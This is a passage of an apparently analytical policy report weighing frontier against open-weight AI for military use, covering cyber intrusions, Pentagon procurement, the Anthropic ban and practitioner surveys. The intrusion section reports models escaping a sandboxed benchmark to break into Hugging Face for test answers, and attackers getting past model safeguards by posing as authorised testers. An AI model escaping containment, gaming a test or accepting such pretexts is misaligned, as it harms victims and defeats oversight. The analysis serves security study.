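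Actual speed-ups seem much smaller than tenfold. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. The same gain in the example above would shorten the ten-year programme by about six months. This is only a rough guide, because the scientists estimated their own savings and few of them are likely to design weapons.

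The survey also found signs that faster thinking creates backlogs at later stages of research. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. This is likely to affect weapons programmes more than most civilian research, because they depend on scarce test ranges and specialised suppliers.

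The calculation treats the length of the later stages as fixed, but a better model might shorten them by choosing better designs to test. If one in 10 of its candidates works, a team needs 10 tests on average to find a working design, compared with 20 if a weaker model's candidates work one time in 20. At one test a month, the better model saves ten months, far more than it saves by designing quickly. This is probably the best argument for frontier access in weapons research, although no published result measures such a difference between frontier and open-weight models.

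Software changes are another exception because they need little manufacturing. If design takes 80% of a 90-day update to a drone's software, a frontier model that speeds up design tenfold would cut the update to about 25 days, while a weaker model that speeds it up fivefold would cut it to about 32. That one-week difference could matter when both sides keep changing their equipment in response to each other.

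A model might also produce a design that a weaker one would never find, as Mythos Preview may have done with HAWK. The possible leap in undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues describe would be an example. A rival with a weaker model couldn't then catch up by working longer. But a codebreaker can show that an idea works by running it on a server for an afternoon, while a weapons design needs years of testing, during which the rival may reach the same idea.

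### General models and specialised scientific models

Some of the best scientific AI isn't a language model. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised model trained at Livermore on simulations and past experiments. Before the laboratory's successful fusion experiment of December 2022, the model gave a probability of more than 70% that the experiment would release more energy than the lasers delivered. A model like this could help a laboratory decide which expensive experiments are worth running.

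A frontier language model can't easily replace a tool whose accuracy comes from a laboratory's private simulations and test results, and a rival can't download the tool. Better general models would reduce the laboratory's advantage only if they could work out the relationships in that data from public science, which is much harder for secret materials and equipment than for published ones.

General models are more useful for the tasks surrounding specialised models, such as reading papers, writing simulation code and deciding what to try next. Frontier models probably have their greatest advantage in programming, where CAISI found a wide gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. However, physicists can test simulation code against known results, so a laboratory using an open-weight model could correct many of the model's mistakes, though this would take extra time.

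## AI-run intrusions and the work of countering an adversary's AI

Cyber espionage is the military use of AI with the best public record of real operations. That record covers only detected intrusions, so it probably makes AI-run attacks look easier to notice than they are and may miss the most capable attackers. The table draws on Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI (2026) and Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026).

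| Case | Model | AI's share of the work | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Claude, version not named | 80–90% of tactical work | Anthropic, on its own service | A handful of breaches among about 30 targets |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger OpenAI prototype | Practically all | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring, and OpenAI's staff | Access to some internal datasets and credentials |
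| Asian government, July 2026 | Unknown | High, but no agreed figure | Government monitoring units | 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records |

### What the attackers needed

Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group behind the 2025 campaign. The group's members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and told it they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Nearly all their other tools were ordinary security programs that anyone can download.

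Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At that ratio, one person could supervise about two dozen such attacks at once. The real number would be lower, because Claude's reports sometimes included credentials that didn't work, and operators had to check them.

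Analysts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2025) thought the group had gained speed and scale, but doubted that AI agents would make well-secured government networks easier to break into. One added that a capable state can attack with common tools and save its secret ones for later.

Frontier access may have mattered at the time. The group chose an American service whose provider could monitor it, which suggests that it had no alternative it considered as good or didn't expect to be caught. A similar group has better options now. In government tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months after the campaign. A group can also download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines, where no provider can monitor it.

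Some Chinese groups seem to have switched to open models already. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that hackers linked to the Chinese state launched over twice as many attacks once they used DeepSeek and similar open models to scout targets and write malware. TeamT5 measured attempts, however, so the number of successful attacks may not have doubled.

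Nobody has identified the model used in the Asian government case. The Israeli security firm Dream reconstructed the attack from the agents' working files. Dream didn't name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed an AI-assisted attack on its agencies in July. According to Lee, up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems and got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test.

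Accounts differ on how far the agents got and how much they did alone. Lagonsin reports that they moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, while AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) says only that they scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Dream, which sells security to governments, stressed the agents' autonomy.

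The newest cases involve Artex, an attack tool that relies on whichever language model the user connects to it. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used Artex against several American agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The targets included systems used by the CIA and FBI, although the CIA system was unclassified, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

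Artex mostly tries to exploit known flaws that the victim hasn't patched (Constantin, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, 2026). It does this very quickly, and the FBI says some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, 2026). The FBI also links Artex to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions (JC Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). None of this seems to need a frontier model, since open-weight models can easily try known exploits at speed.

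The operator and the software around the model may matter more than the model itself. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps. Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out by the software they build around a model. That software spreads as freely as open weights. Artex's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but researchers had found 8,427 Artex control pages online by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal (ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026)). Some of these pages belong to researchers rather than attackers.

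Frontier ability seems to have mattered most in the breach of Hugging Face, which involved no state. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It had reduced the models' refusals and given them no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

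OpenAI says the models did this without seeing the source code, which makes the incident more relevant to military software than most tests. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time, would probably have failed, since it got only a third of the way through a much simpler cyber range.

### Flaws disclosed and flaws exploited

In October 2026, developers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but names no model and gives no figure for AI's share of the discoveries. The disclosed flaws were not necessarily used in attacks, and defenders scanning with frontier models could have found many of them. The clearest harm Lambert describes is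 strain on incident responders.

A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. After the October wave, he largely stood by this but was nervous, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

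Two months without a disaster is weak evidence about what states could do in a war, because a state that had prepared an attack on a rival's power grid would have good reason not to use it in peacetime.

Figures on exploited flaws have the same limitation, but they give some idea of everyday attacks. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded during the year passed 100,000 by mid-November. That total had roughly doubled in a year, while VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

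Another count shows a slower rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Both counts show that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but they differ on whether exploitation is keeping up with discovery.

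Attackers don't seem especially drawn to AI-found flaws so far. VulnCheck estimated in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of them, as Poireault reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). Many of those flaws were new at the time, and attackers may use more of them later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

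For a military planner, the exploited share is a poor measure of danger. It counts a flaw once whether attackers used it against one machine or a million, and it leaves out any flaw that a state has found and kept secret.

### Whether the defender needs the better model

A defender has to detect an intrusion, work out who is responsible and stop it before it does serious damage. Over a longer period, the defender also has to understand the AI its rival uses. A better model would help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

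Detection depends heavily on how much noise the attacker makes. Suppose each action an intruder takes has a small, independent chance of raising an alarm that the defender recognises. The chance of catching the intruder then grows with the number of actions, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts:

| Actions by the intruder | Caught, if the defender spots 1 in 10,000 | Caught, if the defender spots 1 in 1,000 |
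|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% |
| 17,000 | 82% | Almost always |

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events when it was attacked. Even a very weak detector would probably have caught an intruder that active, however capable its model. A better detector helps far more against a quiet intruder who needs only 200 actions, but in this example the defender still misses most such intruders. Real alarms aren't independent, because an intruder who knows how to avoid one may know how to avoid them all.

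Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, says that attackers who rely on Artex trade stealth and depth for speed. According to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, Amazon executives warn that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. A frontier model might let an attacker be both fast and stealthy. That would be a military advantage, but the recorded cases can't show it, because stealthy attacks are the least likely to be recorded.

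Attribution depends more on the evidence available than on the defender's model. Anthropic could see the 2025 group's instructions because they passed through its service. Hugging Face had only the traces left on its machines and could not tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI recognised its own models. In the Taiwanese case, the clues were linguistic. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that the messages tied to the tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese.

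A weaker model can be the better choice for an attacker. Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop, because the companies behind those models don't report misuse the way Anthropic and OpenAI do. An attacker that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with any provider. For a covert operation, that may matter more than using a model that is a few months more advanced, unless the state behind the operation controls a frontier model itself.

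Responding at machine speed mostly means disconnecting machines and cancelling stolen credentials before the intruder can use them. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI now recommends automatic containment. The difficulty is deciding when to do it. If a needless disconnection costs *C* and leaving a real intruder alone costs *L*, the defender should disconnect whenever the probability of an intrusion is above

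$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

Suppose that cutting off an office laptop by mistake costs $100 and ignoring an intruder on it costs $10,000. The defender should cut the laptop off if the chance of an intruder is above about 1%, and a mediocre model can make that judgment. For a radar during an air raid, the two mistakes might do about equal harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. The defender then needs to tell a 40% chance from a 60% one within seconds. A frontier model would be most useful for decisions like this if it judges them better than a mediocre model, but no published incident has tested whether it does.

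Understanding a rival's AI has the least public evidence of the topics in this section. The NSA (2026) and its partners have described how Chinese companies distil American models, but not how Chinese forces' own models behave. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the Chinese may well have very good models they keep private. According to Axios, Chinese and Japanese models caught up faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

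Open weights make an adversary's AI easier to counter. A defender that suspects a rival of using GLM-5.3 can download the model, run it against a copy of its own network, and learn what traces the model leaves and where it gets stuck. This doesn't require a frontier model. A state facing a closed frontier model can't do the same without access to it, and nobody outside the developer can study an unreleased one. Using a closed frontier model therefore provides some secrecy as well as capability. A state using open weights can get some of that secrecy by retraining its model privately.

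### An unequal contest at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is also the closest recorded case to a contest between AI systems of different strength. OpenAI's models attacked, and Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, which is much weaker at hacking, because safeguards had blocked the frontier models it tried first. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to reconstruct the attack and identify which credentials the attackers had touched.

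This is some evidence that a defender can manage with the weaker model. The defender owns the machines, holds the logs and can shut everything down, so it doesn't have to be as inventive as the attacker. Explaining a break-in is also easier than carrying one out, for much the same reason that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 only after the attackers had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) credits the model with detecting the attack, while Hugging Face describes using it only for the analysis afterwards and doesn't name the model in its alarm system. Hugging Face responded by making sure that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that slow alerting did more harm than a weak model did.

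One uncontrolled incident is weak evidence. The attackers wanted the answers to a test, and a state's operators would have had far more reason to stay hidden. There was also no second defender with a frontier model for comparison. A useful experiment would hold the network and the attacker fixed, change only the defender's model, and measure how long the attacker stayed in the network and how many uncompromised machines the defender disconnected.

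### Resilience or a model to match

If AI defenders had to be as good as AI attackers, a state that fell behind would have no defence until it caught up. OpenAI comes closest to arguing this when it says that security teams need advanced models to help them find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such models, but the claim had some basis, since OpenAI's own models had just broken into another company.

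Frelinger and Mueller propose a different approach, which they call "AGI Rideout". They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, when forces that could survive a first strike made striking first less tempting. Similarly, a rival has less to gain from a cyberattack while it briefly leads in AI if it expects its victim to recover quickly.

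In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave advice that fits both positions. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year and cited no secret sources. They were right at least about exploit-building, since GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at it about two months later.

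The agencies told defenders to use AI too, but most of their practical advice was old: disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access, and rehearsing for a breach. An FBI official quoted by CyberScoop said that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months.

That forecast is reasonable for Artex, which depends on unpatched flaws, but much less convincing for the best attackers. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face partly through previously unknown flaws that had no patch. GPT-6.2 Astra also took over AISI's well-secured Zero Energy range, though nobody was defending it. Resilience against a frontier attacker therefore has to include limiting the damage after it gets in.

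Limiting damage depends much less on having the better model. Suppose an attacker using a frontier model breaks into a network nine times in ten. If the defender divides the network into ten isolated parts, and each break-in exposes only one, the average loss is 9% of the network. On an undivided network, where a break-in exposes everything, a better defensive model that halved the attacker's success rate would still leave an average loss of 45%. The example overstates the benefit of isolation, because some networks can't be divided this way. The parts of an air-defence network, for instance, have to share radar data for the network to work.

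Frontier models are still useful in this approach, mainly for testing. A defender can't be confident that its isolated parts will hold against a frontier attacker unless it has tried to break through them with something equally capable. OpenAI says it now uses its models to strengthen its own test environments. A ministry could do the same with a few weeks of frontier access after each major release, and use simpler tools for daily work. A ministry with only open-weight models could build the same defences, but it would have to test them with models several months behind those an attacker might use.

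## What armed forces have bought and used

Armed forces also show how much they value frontier AI by what they buy, how fast they install it and what they refuse to give up. This evidence comes from institutions with real missions, but it mostly reflects what officials believe. Models are also cheap by military standards. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. That is less than 0.03% of a year's American defence spending, so a government could sensibly pay it even for a tool that will probably make little difference.

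### American orders to use the newest models

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its AI office to get suppliers' latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

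A force that met this target would nearly always have a better model than anyone could download, since open-weight models take several months to catch up. But Hegseth gave no evidence that those months matter for any particular mission. The same deadline applies to campaign planning and office paperwork. If the department had identified tasks that only the newest models can do, it would have had good reason to set a tighter deadline for those tasks and a looser one for the rest.

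The strategy also requires models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use. This requirement conflicts with the department's demand for the newest models whenever the maker of a leading model insists on limits, as Anthropic did within weeks.

President Trump extended the push for faster AI adoption to the intelligence agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to security staff "without delay". He also gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that their staff no longer had less capable AI than the public. He was in effect admitting that, five months after Hegseth set the 30-day target, the public could still use better models than many intelligence officers could. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security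 agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that the agencies were adopting frontier tools too slowly.

NSPM-11 puts less emphasis on frontier models than that order suggests. It directs agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" technology and to choose what best suits the intended use. It also requires them to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or alter a system that American forces depend on. An open-weight model meets that condition once an agency has its own copy. With a closed model, the agency needs an enforceable contract or a copy installed on its own network, and it still depends on the supplier for updates.

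Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that the United States is a large customer for a technology it didn't design, can't replicate and can't easily give up.

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

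BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days of early access, while some in the industry wanted 14. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking. Thirty days of early access would lengthen the frontier's lead by roughly 14% to 25%, and 90 days would have lengthened it by 43% to 75%.

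These percentages assume that the government can use the model operationally during the early period. Trump's order lets developers attach conditions on use, so an agency might be able to test a model but not run missions with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part.

### How long fielding takes

The known fielding times are much longer than 30 days. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its cloud for Top Secret data, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, which doesn't say when the 18 months began. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on the more recent ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified work, began in February 2026 and that an OpenAI official expected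 it in early July. It went live on 31 August.

According to ExecutiveGov, Pentagon official Cameron Stanley said that it takes up to two years to authorise software to operate, and warned that models could be out of date before anyone uses them.

| Case | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's target | 30 days | Public release to deployment |
| ChatGPT Mil, unclassified | Six to seven months | Start of work to launch |
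| GPT-4 on a Top Secret cloud | 18 months | Starting date unknown |
| Authorisation to operate | Up to 24 months | Approval only |

None of these figures is a fair test of the 30-day target. Installing a supplier's first product should take longer than updating it, and ChatGPT Mil may have launched with a much newer model than the one OpenAI offered in February. To judge the target, outsiders would need to know which version each network runs and when it arrived, but officials tend to mention only "newer versions". The available evidence shows that the department was slow to bring in new suppliers, but not whether it now updates their models quickly.

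A government that wants a frontier advantage may gain more from faster approvals than from another contract, because each month of delay shortens its period of exclusive use.

Even a current model can be of little use without good software around it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems.

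By then, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so the official was not comparing a frontier model with an old one. The official blamed being unable to connect other programs to the portal, build agents, or use it inside an email inbox. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026) reports large numbers of agents on the same portal, so others at the Pentagon seem able to build some kinds. But even if the official heavily exaggerated the difference, it could still exceed the benefit of a slightly better model.

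The portal's popularity is poor evidence that the military needs frontier AI. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that this growth took six months, and that staff typically use the platform to write job descriptions and reports to Congress. Fortune (2026) describes most military work as unclassified, routine and heavy on documents. An open-weight model could do much of this work well enough, so the figures are mainly evidence that staff want some kind of AI tool.

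### The break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, one of the leading frontier models, from its systems, which gave outsiders a rare look at how much it depended on the model. U.S. forces had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In February 2026, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, where the data company Palantir supplied it.

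Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

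Many staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives (Air Force Times, 2026). Some delayed switching away from Claude, and others prepared to return to it if the two sides settled. One contractor said that Claude gave the best results, while xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question, according to Parameter. Even an official threatening to cut Anthropic off told Axios that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

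Users thought completely replacing the model could take up to 18 months, mostly because they would have to rebuild its connections to other systems and check that everything still worked, according to Capacity. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement would take 12 to 18 months, Fine Day Radio reports.

The change took about seven months. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence, which had switched months earlier. In early October, about a month after the 180 days ran out, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The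 exit was delayed because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He thought the real mistake had been relying on a single model, since any supplier might fall behind. In March, he had told Fortune that Anthropic was "deeply embedded" partly because its rivals had been less willing to send engineers to work with the department. If he was right, the department's dependence on Claude was not due only to the model's quality.

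Witnesses on both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Michael was defending his department's decision during a lawsuit, and the IT staff who objected in March had only recently persuaded their colleagues to use Claude. Michael also compared newer versions of ChatGPT with whichever Claude models the department had installed before the dispute, which favours the replacements. None of the officials gave figures for errors, speed or missions affected.

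The Pentagon seems to have run a better comparison. Tax Heal's *Pentagon Tests OpenAI and Google Models to Replace Anthropic’s Claude* reports that 25 experienced users in five commands gave identical prompts to OpenAI's and Google's models. The results would be useful if the Pentagon published them. The comparison would have been almost exactly the test that a state without frontier access needs if the Pentagon had also included a current open-weight model and hidden which model wrote each answer.

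The Pentagon replaced one frontier supplier with others. It gave up a model many users considered the best in exchange for unrestricted terms, and was able to keep working. This suggests that it valued control more than the advantage of the best closed model over the next best. But the next-best closed model may be only weeks behind, so the episode is weak evidence of what the Pentagon would lose by falling back on open-weight models.

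Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts under different laws. The courts didn't need to settle how useful Claude was, so they didn't. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and ruled for Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Thayer objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

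The appeals court in Washington took a view closer to Thayer's. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion, and the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk. Seventeen former officials then urged the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

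### Frontier models in operations

American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Capacity, citing Reuters, reports that they also used it during the conflict with Iran and kept using it after the ban. One expert quoted by Fine Day Radio called this the clearest sign of how much the Pentagon relied on it.

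The reports don't describe what Claude contributed to either operation. On Maven, it sorted and analysed intelligence. A better model might save hours on this work or find a connection that analysts had missed, but Claude might also have produced summaries that made no difference. The United States had large advantages in aircraft, satellites and trained troops in both operations, so their success can't show that AI mattered. Continued use after the ban is better evidence that staff found Claude valuable, although it could also have continued because Claude was difficult to remove from so many systems.

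Even if Claude was essential in January, a comparable model is now available to anyone with enough computing hardware. The newest Claude model at the time of the raid was Opus 4.5, and the military may well have had an older one. By June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Opus 4.5 is unlikely to keep a decisive lead in summarising intelligence for much longer. A state that downloaded GLM-5.2 would still lack Maven's data and its connections to American sensors, which are much harder to copy than the model.

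The NSA provides stronger evidence that some users value a particular frontier model. Although the agency is part of the Pentagon, it kept using Anthropic's Mythos Preview after the ban, according to a Breaking Defense report cited in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Fudan's analysts say the agency was reluctant to give up the model because it is good at finding software flaws. NSPM-11 allows agencies to keep a banned supplier for up to a year where national security requires it, and the analysts think this exception was designed partly for such cases.

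The NSA took a political risk by keeping Mythos Preview, a banned supplier's model, so it probably expected a real benefit. The timing also fits the test results, since no open-weight model matched Mythos at building exploits until August. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking, so the NSA had a closed alternative. It may have wanted both because different models find different flaws, or it may not have wanted to rebuild a working system. Neither explanation requires Mythos to be irreplaceable. It is unclear whether the NSA stopped using Mythos in October, when the rest of the Pentagon did.

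Maven's users moved to other models within months and, according to Michael, preferred them. By contrast, the NSA, which attacks and defends computer networks, reportedly held on to a specific model. This is only one case, known second-hand, but it fits the evidence from simulated attacks, the task where the gap between models is widest.

### Open-weight models in China and the United States

Chinese military bodies have bought and tried models that anyone can download. Anthropic mentions military purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles, and designers at Shenyang have used DeepSeek in aircraft research. These cases show that Chinese officers and engineers expect a model behind the frontier to be useful. Neither these cases nor the Pentagon's purchases of frontier models show that the models are good enough to win a battle.

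China's choice is also weak evidence of what its forces would prefer, because they can't openly buy the best American models. According to Fudan's account of reports by Axios and Reuters, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 June because it feared that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain them. Even with unlimited access, Chinese commanders might avoid an American service that could record their questions or stop working in a crisis.

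The Chinese hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign had access to a frontier model, Claude, and used it even though DeepSeek's open-weight models were free. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so the group might choose differently now.

Open weights may also help Chinese units adopt new models quickly, since they can install and modify them without a supplier's permission. But an announcement that a unit is using DeepSeek doesn't reveal how long the model took to install, which version the unit has, how many people use it or what they do with it.

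The United States is keeping the option of open-weight models too. In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to supply AI for classified networks. The companies include Nvidia and Reflection, which both develop open-weight models. The agreements don't show how well such models work on classified networks. Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, reported that it was unclear when any of the companies' models would be available there.

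McSpadden, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, argues that open models suit much of this work. A unit can inspect them, train them further on its own material and run them without an outside connection. He would use them for jobs such as writing daily flight orders, anticipating shortages and piecing together fragmentary intelligence reports. He still expects the military to need closed models for some missions involving sensitive intelligence sources, advanced weapons or strategic planning. He offers no test results for either claim, and the mission-analysis experiment suggests that the gap between open and closed models is small in at least some planning work.

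The June export controls also showed that states outside the United States could lose access to American models. After the Commerce Department imposed the controls, Anthropic switched off the two models worldwide, for US allies as well as rivals. Access later returned, but a force that relied on either model for its operations would have been without it in the meantime.

The risk of losing access can outweigh a modest advantage in capability. Suppose a closed model makes a force 10% more effective at some task than an open one would, and losing access leaves the force with no useful AI. The force should choose the open model if the chance of losing access when it matters is above about 9%. If only the closed model can do the task, even unreliable access is worth having. A force can also avoid the choice by keeping an open-weight model installed as a backup, so that it loses only the closed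 model's extra effectiveness if it is cut off.

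## What national security practitioners judge in surveys and crisis exercises

An armed force's purchases reflect the judgement of the few officials who approve them, while surveys reach many more practitioners. In crisis exercises, practitioners respond to hypothetical events, such as a rival suddenly pulling ahead in AI. Both methods are useful for learning what experienced people want, what holds their institutions back and how they might react, but they can't show whether the rival's better model would have the effect those people fear.

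### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the participants, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but before any open-weight model matched it at building exploits.

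The participants agreed to answer questions about AI for 30 to 50 minutes in exchange for $150, so they probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do. About 55% gave technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16% each for cybersecurity and intelligence. All of them were based in the United States, so the survey can't show what Chinese officials believe.

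The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. In 2025, it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Many of the survey's questions are about catastrophes and loss of control, which also concern the institute, and the institute's involvement may have influenced who took part. This is a bigger problem for the answers about risk than for the rankings of military uses.

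Most questions asked people to choose from a list, rank their top three options or rate each one. Others asked them to divide 100 points between areas of funding, estimate probabilities or write answers in their own words. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

| Subject | Most common answers |
|---|---|
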